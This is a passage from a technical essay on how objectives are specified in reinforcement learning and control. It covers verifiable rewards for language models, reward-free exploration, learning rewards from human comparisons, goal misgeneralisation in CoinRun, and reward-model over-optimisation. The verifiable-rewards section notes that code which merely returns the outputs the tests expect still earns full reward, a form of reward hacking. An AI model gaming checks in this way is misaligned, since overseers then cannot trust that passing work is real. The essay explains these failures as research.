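The learner does have to receive the reward numbers. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which the learner can't always observe the reward, for example because a human supervisor has gone home. The task hasn't changed, since the supervisor would still give the same rewards if present. But if even one reward is never observable, no method can guarantee an optimal policy. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a more valuable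 treasure, but the learner never finds out which. The paper's algorithm eventually assumes the worst about going left and takes the gold, even if the treasure is there. Handling missing rewards this way is a choice about how cautious to be.

### A program that checks the answer

Since 2025, developers of large language models have relied heavily on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's output and assigns the reward. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code against tests. The reward is typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

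For plain text, the plant model is trivial. The state is the text so far, an action adds a word or part of a word, and the next state is the longer text. Developers know these dynamics exactly but still need the checker, because the dynamics are the same for right and wrong answers. The language model faces dynamics that nobody has written down only when it also runs commands on a computer or searches the web.

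A common version of the policy gradient samples several answers to the same problem and subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward. If two of eight answers pass, the average is 0.25, so the update weights each correct answer by +0.75 and each wrong one by −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Extremum seeking stopped in the same way when its sensor gave a constant reading.

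When a program can check a task's results, the designer needs to supply only an answer or a set of tests, not a method for solving the problem. This makes the objective easier to specify. For essays or advice, developers often train a separate model on human judgements to issue the reward. Even a good checker misses what it does not test, so a right answer reached through faulty reasoning earns the full reward. Code that merely returns the outputs the tests expect also earns it, which is a form of reward hacking.

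### Exploring before anyone names a reward

Learning how the plant behaves and learning what the designer wants can happen at different times. The learner in Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, first explores without any task reward. It then receives one or more reward functions and must find a near-optimal policy for each, without further access to the plant. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove that the exploration takes at most

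c[H⁵S²Aι/ε² + S⁴AH⁷ι³/ε] episodes, with ι = log(SAH/(pε)),

where c is a constant. With probability at least 1 − p, every resulting policy is within ε of the optimum. This holds for any number of rewards, even if the designer picks each one after seeing the policy for the last.

The algorithm takes each state and time step in turn and sets an artificial reward of 1 for being in that state at that time. An existing learning algorithm uses this reward to find a policy that gets there. The exploration algorithm then collects data by choosing among these policies at random and running them. It can ignore states that no policy can reach with appreciable probability, because they hardly affect the value of any policy. It uses the data to estimate all the transition probabilities, then plans with them.

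These estimates are a plant model, so the method isn't model-free. Leaving the reward open also takes more data. About SAH²/ε² episodes suffice for one known reward, but any reward-free method needs at least about S²AH²/ε² in the worst case, which is 100 times as many with 100 states. Intuitively, a learner that knows the reward in advance can ignore much of the plant because it needs only the average value of what follows each action, whereas preparing for all possible rewards requires the whole distribution over next states.

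The extra data can still be useful if the designer tries several handcrafted rewards in turn, as *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes. Once the designer has estimated the transition probabilities, they can calculate the policy for each candidate reward before running the plant, just as they could calculate the table of gains for different values of ρ.

### Counting questions about the reward

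Standard sample bounds don't show how much of the work goes into the objective, because they assume that every step in the plant comes with a reward that takes no effort to supply. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) points out that constructing rewards takes significant human labour. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the learner sees a reward only if it accepts a fixed penalty, and must decide when the information is worth that penalty. Calculating the exact value of the information is intractable even for the simplest problems, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts.

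Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, give separate bounds for steps and questions. Their learner explores first, then asks a person whether selected actions were good or bad. The number of questions is at most about

H × dim²/Δ²,

where dim measures the complexity of the set of possible reward functions, and Δ is how far the person's chance of a correct answer stays above one half. The bound contains neither the complexity of the plant nor the target accuracy ε. Exploration takes more episodes as ε shrinks, but the number of questions doesn't grow, because each action is simply good or bad. Once the learner has classified all the collected examples correctly, further questions about them add nothing.

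In a small simulation with Δ = 0.05, learning a policy within 0.01 of the optimum took about 2,000 steps in the environment but only about 150 questions. Choosing informative questions reduced the number needed to get within 0.02 from about 200 to about 70.

The bound depends heavily on how often the person answers correctly. Someone who is right at least 80% of the time has a Δ of 0.3. For someone who is right only 55% of the time, Δ is 0.05 and the bound is 36 times as large. Kong and Yang also assume that the set of possible reward functions is known and contains one that fits the person's answers. The number of questions measures how long it takes to communicate an objective and leaves out the difficulty of finding the right one. If the person is consistently wrong about what is good, the method efficiently learns the wrong objective.

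### The price of having no model

The linear quadratic regulator shows what a learner loses without the plant model when the objective stays the same. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner that starts with some gain K, estimates the gradient of the total cost C(K) from simulated runs, and adjusts K in the direction that lowers C(K).

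In the small plant from the first section, with u = −Kx and a start at x = 1, the total cost is C(K) = (1 + ρK²)/(K(2 − K)). Suppose the learner tries gains of 0.25 and 0.35. If ρ = 1, the costs are 2.43 and 1.94, so the learner should raise the gain. If ρ = 100, the costs are 16.6 and 22.9, so it should lower the gain. The formula for C(K) came from the plant model, but the learner needs only the two totals. Extremum seeking gets its gradient in much the same way.

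With three or more state variables, the cost can be non-convex. Two gains may both stabilise the plant while the gain halfway between them makes it unstable. Fazel and colleagues still prove that gradient descent finds the global optimum. Their key result is that, when the initial states vary enough, a gain's cost exceeds the minimum by at most a constant times the squared size of the gradient, so a search can't stop at a poor gain where the gradient is zero. The amount of data the model-free version needs grows only polynomially with the relevant properties of the problem.

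The proof requires a first gain that already stabilises the plant. In the small example, any K between 0 and 2 does this. Outside that range the total cost is infinite, so it can't show which way to change K. Fazel and colleagues suspect that local search can't avoid this requirement. They cite a model-based method that doesn't have the requirement, so here the model-free designer needs some knowledge of the plant that the model-based designer doesn't need.

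The model-free learner can also need much more data. *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2018) first compares two ways of estimating the long-run cost of a given controller. The model-based method fits a matrix that predicts the next state from the present one, then uses it to calculate the cost. The model-free method, temporal-difference learning, estimates the cost from the states visited and the costs received. After a long run of T steps on a certain family of plants with n state variables, the squared error is at most proportional to n²/T for the model-based method and at least proportional to n³/T for the model-free one. With ten state variables, the model-free method therefore needs roughly ten times as much data to reach the same error, ignoring constant factors.

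The model-based method is also given the cost weights, while the model-free method receives only the cost of each step. This difference can't explain the gap. Each step's cost is an exact quadratic function of the state, so with ten state variables, 55 sufficiently varied readings would determine the weights needed for this controller. The model-free method needs most of the extra data because it doesn't fit a model of the plant. Tu and Recht find a further gap, of several factors of the state and input dimensions, when policy gradient is used to choose a controller for a simple class of plants. Their plants are linear, as the model-based method assumes, which favours that method. On a plant that no available model fits well, a model-free method may find the better controller.

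### What a reward can't express

The reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single received number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces it to Sutton in 2004. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues treat it as a question of which preferences a reward can represent.

Some simple preferences cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the state and the action. Suppose the owner of the two-state room is equally happy with heating that is always on or always off, but objects to switching between them because it wears out the boiler. If both constant policies earn the maximum from either starting state, then heating is a best action when the room is cold, and turning the heating off is a best action when the room is warm. A policy that takes these two actions also earns the maximum, even though it switches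 the heating at every step.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express, and they give efficient algorithms that determine whether a suitable reward exists and construct one if it does. Bowling and colleagues object to one kind of counterexample, in which two policies differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. No reward can rank one of these policies above the other, but few designers would want such a ranking.

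A designer can often get around the limit. The boiler's owner can add the previous setting to the state and subtract reward for each change after the first choice. A designer can also use several reward numbers, which together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies, as *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that a single number can't express the view that two outcomes have no common measure. Someone who considers comfort and pollution incomparable must weight one against the other before the learner can use them as a single reward.

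### Automating the learning rule

Designers can automate much of the learning algorithm while keeping the reward. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), a neural network replaces a handwritten update such as Q-learning's. The network produces the targets towards which an agent's policy and predictions move. A second learning process adjusts the network so that the agents it trains earn more reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms in future.

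The reward then evaluates both the agent's actions and the learning rule. On benchmarks such as Atari games, it comes from scoring rules that people wrote. Using different scores could change the learned rule as well as the agent's behaviour.

### When a correct reward isn't enough

An agent can also receive the right reward throughout training and still learn the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids obstacles and is rewarded for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains capable in new conditions but appears to pursue a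 different goal.

In another of their games, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the agent routinely collected them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

A success rate may not show whether an agent has learned to seek the coin, because an agent that just runs right often bumps into it. According to *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end still got it in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%.

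The reward function in CoinRun was correct wherever the coin was. But the agent received rewards only in the states it visited, and in those states a reward for reaching the coin was indistinguishable from a reward for reaching the end. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the training levels, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. The designer therefore has to choose training situations that separate the intended goal from its likely substitutes, even when the reward function is correct.

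Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues more generally that in model-free policy-gradient methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and the trained agent need not aim for reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal, earning reward and reaching red objects. Theorems that guarantee an optimal policy, as in the two-state room, require the learner to keep trying every action in every state, and Turner argues that no real-world agent will explore this way. He says he has not analysed language models, which already have many concepts before reinforcement learning begins.

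Turner concludes that a reward is best understood as a reinforcement schedule, not as a statement of which outcomes are better. This view doesn't remove the need for an objective, because a schedule that reinforces putting rubbish in the bin but not leaving it on the floor still ranks one behaviour above the other, and somebody has to choose that schedule. But his argument shows that choosing the schedule may not be enough to determine what the agent ends up pursuing.

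Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show how training can accept an agent that pursues a substitute for the intended goal. Suppose total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in 1% of training levels. An agent that always pursues the substitute loses at most 0.01 on average in training, so if training accepts any policy within 0.02 of the best, it may accept this one. If the goals conflict in 95% of levels after deployment, and the agent loses more than 0.8 in each of those levels, its average loss is more than 0.76. The theorem shows that training permits this outcome, but it doesn't show that the outcome is likely.

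Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training against an adversary that chooses levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. An agent that ignores the coin will then keep meeting levels in which the coin is somewhere else. They prove that any policy within ε of the best under this criterion is also within ε of the best in deployment, whatever the mix of levels. In their experiments, practical versions of this method were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed. The guarantee assumes that the designer can generate the rare levels in which the goals conflict and that the reward is reliable in them. They acknowledge that, in practice, the reward may be wrong in those levels.

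## Can the objective be learned from people instead of written down?

Model-free reinforcement learning needs a reward for every step, and a learner may take millions of steps, too many for people to score by hand. But people can answer a few hundred questions about which of two behaviours is better, and a program can fit a reward function to their answers. The aim, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, is to "remove the need for humans to write goal functions". If this works, the learner has a complete reward function that no designer specified.

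### From comparisons to a reward function

Suppose the occupant of the heated room lives through two nights, A and B, and picks the better one. Let R(A) be the total reward of night A. The usual assumption is that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the two rewards are equal, the occupant picks A half the time. If A's reward is one unit higher, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is three units higher, 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings gives their chances of winning in much the same way.

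The program then searches for the R that makes the recorded answers most probable (maximum likelihood) by minimising the loss −Σ log P(answer given). If A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference R(A) − R(B) is about 1. If A wins all 100, the best-fitting difference is infinite, so programs usually penalise extreme values. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises R.

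When the designer already knows the form of the objective, a few answers from a person can narrow down its parameters. For example, the small plant from the first section has a cost of x² + ρu² summed over time, and the occupant could try controllers with gains of 0.99, 0.62 and 0.095. If she answers without mistakes, she prefers 0.62 to 0.99 when her ρ is above 0.32, and 0.095 to 0.62 when it is above 10.9. So if she likes the 0.62 controller best, her ρ is between 0.32 and 10.9, and she doesn't need to know what ρ is to tell the designer this. A neural network can represent far more kinds of reward than this formula, but it needs more answers.

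### The backflip and what followed

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that the method could handle complex tasks at a reasonable cost. Earlier researchers had learned from comparisons on much simpler problems. In the 2017 system, three processes run at the same time:

1. The learner acts, and adjusts its policy to earn more of the predicted reward.
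2. A person watches pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They pick the better clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them.
3. The program refits the neural network that predicts the reward, using all the answers so far.

Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, by making 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour. They presented the result as a video. A reward for backflips can also be written by hand, although they thought it unclear how anyone would write one for such behaviours. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) trains a baseline agent on a hand-coded reward that grows with the number of backflips in a given time, and credits that reward to Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper. The hand-coded reward may not produce backflips as good as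 those learned from comparisons.

In one test, the known rewards of eight simulated robotics tasks were hidden from the learner. After 700 human comparisons per task, it did nearly as well as a learner that received the true reward. Results on seven Atari games were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game, and the learner trained on human answers never beat the first level of Qbert. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run.

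Christiano and colleagues also had to keep the simulator from revealing the task. In the standard versions of some tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the learner information about the task even if it sees no reward, so they removed these endings. A rule like this can easily introduce an objective, even though nobody thinks of it as a reward.

Researchers then applied the method to language models. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces its development from a 2019 system in which people chose among four completions of a text, through pairwise comparisons of summaries, to general chat models. Developers fit a reward model, a separate model that issues the reward, to the pairwise preferences of many crowdworkers.

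### Where judging is easier than describing

The argument for comparisons is that people can often recognise what they want when they can't describe or demonstrate it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is hard to write its reward as a function of its sensor readings, but most people can tell good scrambled eggs from bad. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them.

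This argument fails when people can't see what matters. The standard rewards in the robotics tasks penalise large torques, but torques aren't visible in a video. Comparing videos could not have taught the learner to avoid large torques, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty from the tasks. The heated room has the same problem if the occupant never sees the fuel bill. She then always prefers the night that was closer to her ideal temperature, so the fitted ρ is 0 and the best gain for that ρ is 1. If she would have chosen ρ = 100 after seeing the bill, the value of her objective under this controller is 101, compared with a minimum of 10.5.

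People can also misjudge work when they can see all of it. A reader who can't follow a long proof may prefer an elegant but wrong proof to a clumsy but correct one, and a reward fitted to those preferences will then score such wrong proofs higher.

### Predictive controllers tuned by comparison

Control engineers have used people's comparisons to choose the weights and other settings of predictive controllers. Software can search for good settings automatically, but only if somebody defines a score for the controller's overall performance. *Preference-based MPC calibration* (Zhu, Bemporad and Piga, 2020) replaces the score with a person who compares each experiment with the best so far.

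Their algorithm, GLISp, fits a function Ĵ(θ) that is lower for settings θ that the person preferred. It picks the next settings to try by minimising

Ĵ(θ)/ΔĴ − δz(θ),

where ΔĴ is the range of Ĵ over the settings already tried. The function z is zero at those settings and positive everywhere else, so the second term rewards trying something new. With δ = 0, the search can miss the best settings. With a very large δ, it ignores the person's answers.

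They tested the method on two simulated plants, with 50 experiments and 49 comparisons for each. Zhu did all the judging. In the first test, the controller had to bring the concentration in a chemical reactor from 8.56 to 2 kilomoles per cubic metre, quickly and without using too much energy for cooling. They also wrote a score with one term each for duration, changes in coolant temperature and final error, and ran a similar algorithm on it. The two resulting controllers performed about equally well. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they had built the score by trial and error to match Zhu's preferences. But the comparisons do save the work of building the score, which took trials that aren't counted in the 50 experiments run with it.

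The second plant was a car that had to keep its lane and overtake a slower one. After several failed attempts to write a score, the researchers used 49 comparisons to produce a controller they found satisfactory. But Zhu used written guidelines to make her judgements. Finishing the controller's calculations in time came first. The other criteria covered lane keeping, distance and comfort, speed, and steering, and when those conflicted, safer driving took priority. The researchers had also fixed the reference speeds, a minimum sideways distance of 3 metres and the weights on tracking errors. The comparisons determined the five remaining settings. The controller used a model of the car, though the tuning algorithm didn't.

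More recent work relies more on comparisons. *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences* (2025) fits a model to comparisons of whole trajectories and uses it directly as the controller's objective. *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) extends this with two ways of choosing which pairs to show, meant to require fewer answers than showing random pairs.

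### Exoskeletons: energy use or preference

Engineers have tuned exoskeletons, powered frames that help their wearers move, using either a measured signal or human judgement. The measured signal is usually metabolic cost, the energy that the wearer's body uses. In *Comparing optimized exoskeleton assistance of the hip, knee, and ankle*, people walk at 1.25 metres per second while equipment analyses their breath and a program adjusts the exoskeleton's torques to reduce metabolic cost. The study credits this method, called human-in-the-loop optimisation, to Zhang and colleagues. As in extremum seeking, nobody writes down how the settings affect metabolic cost.

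Breath measurements are noisy and respond slowly. In *Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy*, an optimiser tried new torque profiles every two minutes, and training and optimisation together took four hours. The optimiser's cost function combined energy use with walking speed, so somebody had to decide how much energy to trade for speed. Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking* that engineers who could measure every relevant factor still wouldn't know how to weight them.

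Ingraham and colleagues let wearers tune an ankle exoskeleton themselves. According to the University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* (2022), wearers touched points on a blank grid while walking on a treadmill. One axis changed the torque and the other its timing, but the researchers didn't tell the wearers this. First-time users took about one minute and 45 seconds on average to confirm their preferred setting. ASME's *Personalizing Assistance for Exoskeletons Matches User Need* describes a version in which the wearer repeatedly chooses between two assistance profiles.

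The first-time users wanted more assistance as they gained experience, and experienced users wanted much more than the first-time users did. A reward function fitted to a beginner's first few minutes would soon have been out of date.

The settings that wearers prefer may not be the ones that save the most energy. Schäfer and colleagues report that Ingraham's study didn't evaluate metabolic cost. *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, a study of a hip exoskeleton, tested this directly and found that preference did not correspond to metabolic cost. It offers two explanations. Wearers may have been unable to sense how much energy they were using, in which case they couldn't judge something they may well have cared about. Or they may have sensed it but cared more about stability or comfort, in which case energy use was the wrong objective. The result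 alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Schäfer and colleagues asked 11 people to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton to their liking, which took 10.9 minutes on average. With their preferred settings, they used 16.6% less energy than when the motors exerted no torque, or an estimated 13.1% less than without the exoskeleton. The preferred timings differed between people by up to 22.5% of a stride. Yet shifting a timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use, so saving energy was little reason to choose one timing over another near the preferred settings. Schäfer and colleagues did not search for each wearer's most economical settings, so it is unknown how far the preferred settings were from those. They also fixed the peak torque at 12 newton-metres, partly for comfort.

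The conflict is clearer for the amount of torque. In *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction*, runners used less energy as the torque rose, up to 0.8 newton-metres per kilogram, which they preferred not to exceed. A program that minimises only energy use could exceed that limit unless the designer adds it.

### Inferring the objective from behaviour

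Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from someone's behaviour, without asking them questions. A closely related problem in control theory is Kalman's inverse problem, which is to determine whether a given controller is optimal for some cost. The main difficulty is that many different rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour.

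Rewards with quite different meanings can also fit equally well. Let Φ(s) be any function of the state, and replace each reward r with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Potential-based shaping adds γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ) to the discounted total at step t. Over a long run, the first term at each step cancels the second term at the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every policy's total from a given starting state changes by this same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

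In the two-state room with c = 3 and γ = 0.5, heating was always the best action. Setting Φ to 4 for the warm room and 0 for the cold one gives these rewards:

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, heat → warm | −1 | 1 |
| Cold, off → cold | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, heat → warm | 2 | 0 |
| Warm, off → cold | 3 | −1 |

The original rewards fit an owner who likes warmth and dislikes paying for fuel. The shaped rewards give 1 for burning fuel and subtract 1 for each step that begins in a warm room, as if the owner enjoyed burning fuel and hated warmth. Both make constant heating optimal, so no one can tell from recordings of an optimal owner which rewards the owner has.

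The difference appears when the plant changes, for example if the heater breaks and burns fuel without warming the room. A learner with the original rewards turns the heater off, while one with the shaped rewards from the table leaves it on forever.

A single comparison can distinguish the original reward from the shaped one. Suppose the owner is asked whether a step of heating is better when it starts in a cold room or a warm one. The original reward is −1 for the cold room and 2 for the warm one, while the shaped rewards are 1 and 0, so the two imply opposite answers. Comparisons can therefore reveal the owner's preferences between situations even when the owner's behaviour does not.

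Behaviour also doesn't show whether a person chose well. In the two-state room, heating gives a reward of −1 now and c at the next step, so someone who plans with discount factor γ heats the room only if γc is greater than 1. An owner who never heats it might have γ = 0.5 and value warmth at only c = 1. But she might instead value warmth at c = 3 and give future comfort too little weight, with γ = 0.2, and regret this every morning. A controller should leave the heating off for the first owner but should probably turn it on for the second.

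Watching her use a faster heater might separate c from γ, provided she is short-sighted in the same way there. Other ambiguities can't be resolved by any amount of watching. For example, someone who perfectly maximises r behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises −r. We rule out the second description by assuming that people more or less pursue what they want, which we can't learn from the recordings.

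Learning from comparisons also depends on an assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want. If a rater always picked the clip they thought was worse, fitting a Bradley–Terry model to those choices would produce a reward that favors the worse clips.

### Over-optimising a learned reward

A fitted reward is most reliable for behaviour similar to what people have compared, but a learner that maximises it may choose very different behaviour. Suppose the occupant compares nights at temperatures between 16°C and 20°C, and her true reward at T°C is −(T − 21)². She prefers the warmer night every time. The rule "warmer is better" agrees with all of her answers, so a program may well fit a reward that rises steadily with temperature. If the heater can reach 35°C, the learner will then heat the room to 35°C. The true reward there is −196, while the worst night she compared scored −25.

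Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. They concluded that people generally need to keep making comparisons while the learner trains. In the heated room, one comparison between a night at 35°C and one at 20°C would have contradicted the rule.

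Even errors that favour no particular behaviour cause some over-optimisation, because choosing the behaviour with the highest fitted reward tends to select one whose reward was overestimated. Suppose 100 behaviours have normally distributed true rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fitted reward adds independent errors with the same distribution. The highest fitted reward is about 3.5 on average, but the true reward of that behaviour is only about 1.8.

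Language models have the same problem. Lambert and colleagues say reward models are known to be over-optimised, meaning that the text keeps changing during training after the reward model's score has stopped rising. They add that developers have seldom released reward models or evaluated them rigorously, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out what these models reward.

### What the designer still specifies

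The designer first has to decide whom to ask. If 60% of raters prefer a warm room and 40% a cool one, the fitted reward is about 0.4 higher for the warm room. A learner that maximises this reward always chooses the warm room, as it would if everyone had agreed. Lambert and colleagues question whose values these aggregated preferences represent, and note that people's preferences drift over time, whereas the learning algorithms are designed for a stable reward.

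The raters also need instructions. Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors one or two sentences describing each task. They asked contractors judging a four-legged robot to prefer clips in which it was standing upright, and the learner then did better than it did with simulated answers based on the true reward. The researchers still had to put part of the objective into words, though an English sentence is much easier to write than a formula.

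Clip length also matters. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame. Training on Qbert may have gone badly because short clips of the game are confusing.

The designer also has to model how people choose between clips. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, so the predicted probability of any answer never exceeds 95%. They also added up rewards within a clip without discounting, which assumes the rater doesn't care when in the clip things happen. The designer must make further choices about the fitting loss, such as how to count ties and how strongly to penalise extreme rewards. These choices are more technical than the choice of ρ, but they too affect which behaviour the learner ends up with.

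OpenAI counts the backflip as 900 bits of feedback, which is as much as 113 characters of text, or about one line of code. Comparisons therefore save effort rather than information, because a rater needs only a few seconds to pick a clip and never has to decide how many points a clean landing is worth. The labour is also cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game take about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

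The strong version of the claim fails here because the designer doesn't have to write a cost or reward function. The weak version still holds, because if the raters answer at random, the fitted differences tend towards zero and the learner has nothing to aim for. Comparisons help most with tasks like the overtaking car, where a person can watch the whole result but nobody can find a workable formula. They help much less when a person can't see the important effects, such as joint torques, because the designer then has to state those parts of the objective separately.

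## Can a controller work with no objective at all?

Some controllers never receive a cost, a reward or a rater's answer, and some language models have improved when trained with random rewards.

Whether these are exceptions depends on what "needing an objective" means. It could mean that somebody has to supply one, or that an observer can describe the behaviour as pursuing one. The claim about model-free methods is that somebody has to supply one, and a description made afterwards is no evidence for that. A physicist can describe a ball settling at the bottom of a bowl as minimising its potential energy, although nobody gave it that aim.

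### A stabiliser without a cost or a model

Let the plant be dx/dt = ax + bu, where b is positive and nobody knows a or b. If a is positive, the plant runs away from zero unless the controller acts. The rule u = −ky, where y is the sensor's reading of x, stabilises the plant once k exceeds a/b, but the designer can't calculate that threshold. The universal stabiliser raises the gain until it is large enough:

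u = −ky, dk/dt = y².

Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, give a short proof that this always works. The rate of change of y² is 2(a − bk)y², which equals 2(a − bk) dk/dt. If k starts at zero and y at y₀, integrating gives

y² = y₀² + 2ak − bk².

The left side can't be negative, but the right side would be if k grew large enough, so k must stay bounded. Since k is the running total of y², that total is finite and y goes to zero. With a = b = 1 and y starting at 1, the gain k settles at 1 + √2, or about 2.41.

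The designer needs only the sign of b. For plants with several state variables, *A Unified Approach to High-Gain Adaptive Controllers* (2009) also assumes that the plant has no unstable zeros. Such zeros made a harmless-looking reference model dangerous in virtual reference tuning.

Nobody writes down a cost function here, so the strong version of the claim fails again. But the controller still has a target, the state at which the sensor reads zero. If the sensor reads y = x + δ, the controller drives x towards −δ. An engineer who wants a room at 20°C sets that objective by subtracting 20 from the thermometer reading before feeding it to the controller.

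A biased sensor also causes a practical problem when a isn't zero. Holding x at −δ then takes a steady input, and since u = −ky and y goes to zero, k has to grow forever to provide it. With a = b = δ = 1, the gain is roughly the cube root of 3t, which is about 14 after 1,000 seconds and 144 after a million. Berger and colleagues show the same growth for a plant with a persistent disturbance and call the strategy impracticable in that case.

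Their remedy is to stop raising the gain whenever |y| is below a tolerance λ. The gain then settles, and the output approaches the band between −λ and λ. Funnel control, the main subject of their survey, goes further and keeps the tracking error inside a time-varying boundary that the designer chooses. These versions are more practical, but the designer must specify more about the desired behavior.

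### Random search within fixed bounds

In 1948 the psychiatrist William Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine of four interconnected units. Each unit carried a magnet, and the machine had to keep all four magnets near their central positions. When one strayed too far, the machine switched to a new random setting, and it kept switching until the magnets stayed within bounds. Ashby called the monitored quantities essential variables, comparing them to quantities such as body temperature, which an animal must keep within limits to survive.

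Such a search can control the small plant from the first section, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t), without a model, a gradient or a score. Suppose a machine draws a gain at random between −10 and 10 and draws again whenever the deviation leaves its bounds. Only gains between 0 and 2 bring the deviation back to zero. They make up a tenth of the range, so the search takes about ten draws on average if each gain is tested long enough to show whether it works.

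The bounds still rank behaviour, but only as acceptable or unacceptable. The machine might stop at a gain of 0.095 or at 0.99, which are optimal for very different values of ρ, and it has no way to choose between them. The builder decided what counted as acceptable by choosing which quantities to monitor and how far they could vary. Bounds are much easier to state than a cost function if the builder doesn't care what happens within them.

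### Copying a demonstrator

Imitation learning replaces the cost function with recordings of someone doing the task. If an expert controls the small plant with u = −0.62x, a program can find the gain K that minimises the sum of (u + Kx)² over the recorded pairs of x and u. This gives K = 0.62 without using ρ. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, imitation learning does not infer what the expert wanted.

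When a controller learns by imitation, its objective comes from the demonstrations and the matching loss, the formula that scores differences between the copy and the original. The choice of loss matters when no copy is perfect. Suppose half of the recorded drivers pass a tree one metre to its left and half pass one metre to its right. The single path that minimises the squared error goes straight into the tree, with an average error of 1 compared with 2 for either side. If the loss instead depends on the probability the learner assigns to each recorded path, the learner can keep both options and choose one.

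Whoever selected the demonstrators decided that their behaviour was worth copying, but the learner copies the demonstrators' mistakes too. Language models also begin by imitating people, because pretraining fits them to predict the next word of human-written text. A model has absorbed a great deal about how people solve problems before reinforcement learning starts.

### Rewards that a learner generates itself

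Some reinforcement learners calculate their own reward. A curious learner predicts what will happen next and receives a reward when it is wrong, so it goes where its predictions still fail. This can work well when surprising places are also useful ones, as in many video games. But suppose the temperature beside an open window fluctuates unpredictably with a variance of 4, while the rest of the room is fully predictable. If the reward is the squared prediction error, the learner eventually receives about 4 per step at the window and nothing elsewhere, so it stays at the window.

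In skill discovery, a learner practises several behaviours and is rewarded when a second program can identify which one it is performing from the states it visits. With eight skills, perfect recognition gives a reward of log 8, or about 2.1. Eight recognisably different ways of falling over receive the same reward as eight ways of walking, so a person must then pick out the useful skills or supply a task reward that selects them.

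Researchers have applied the same idea to language models. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, use the model's confidence as its only reward. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Their measure, self-certainty, is the average over the text of

KL(U ‖ p) = Σ (1/V) log((1/V)/p_j),

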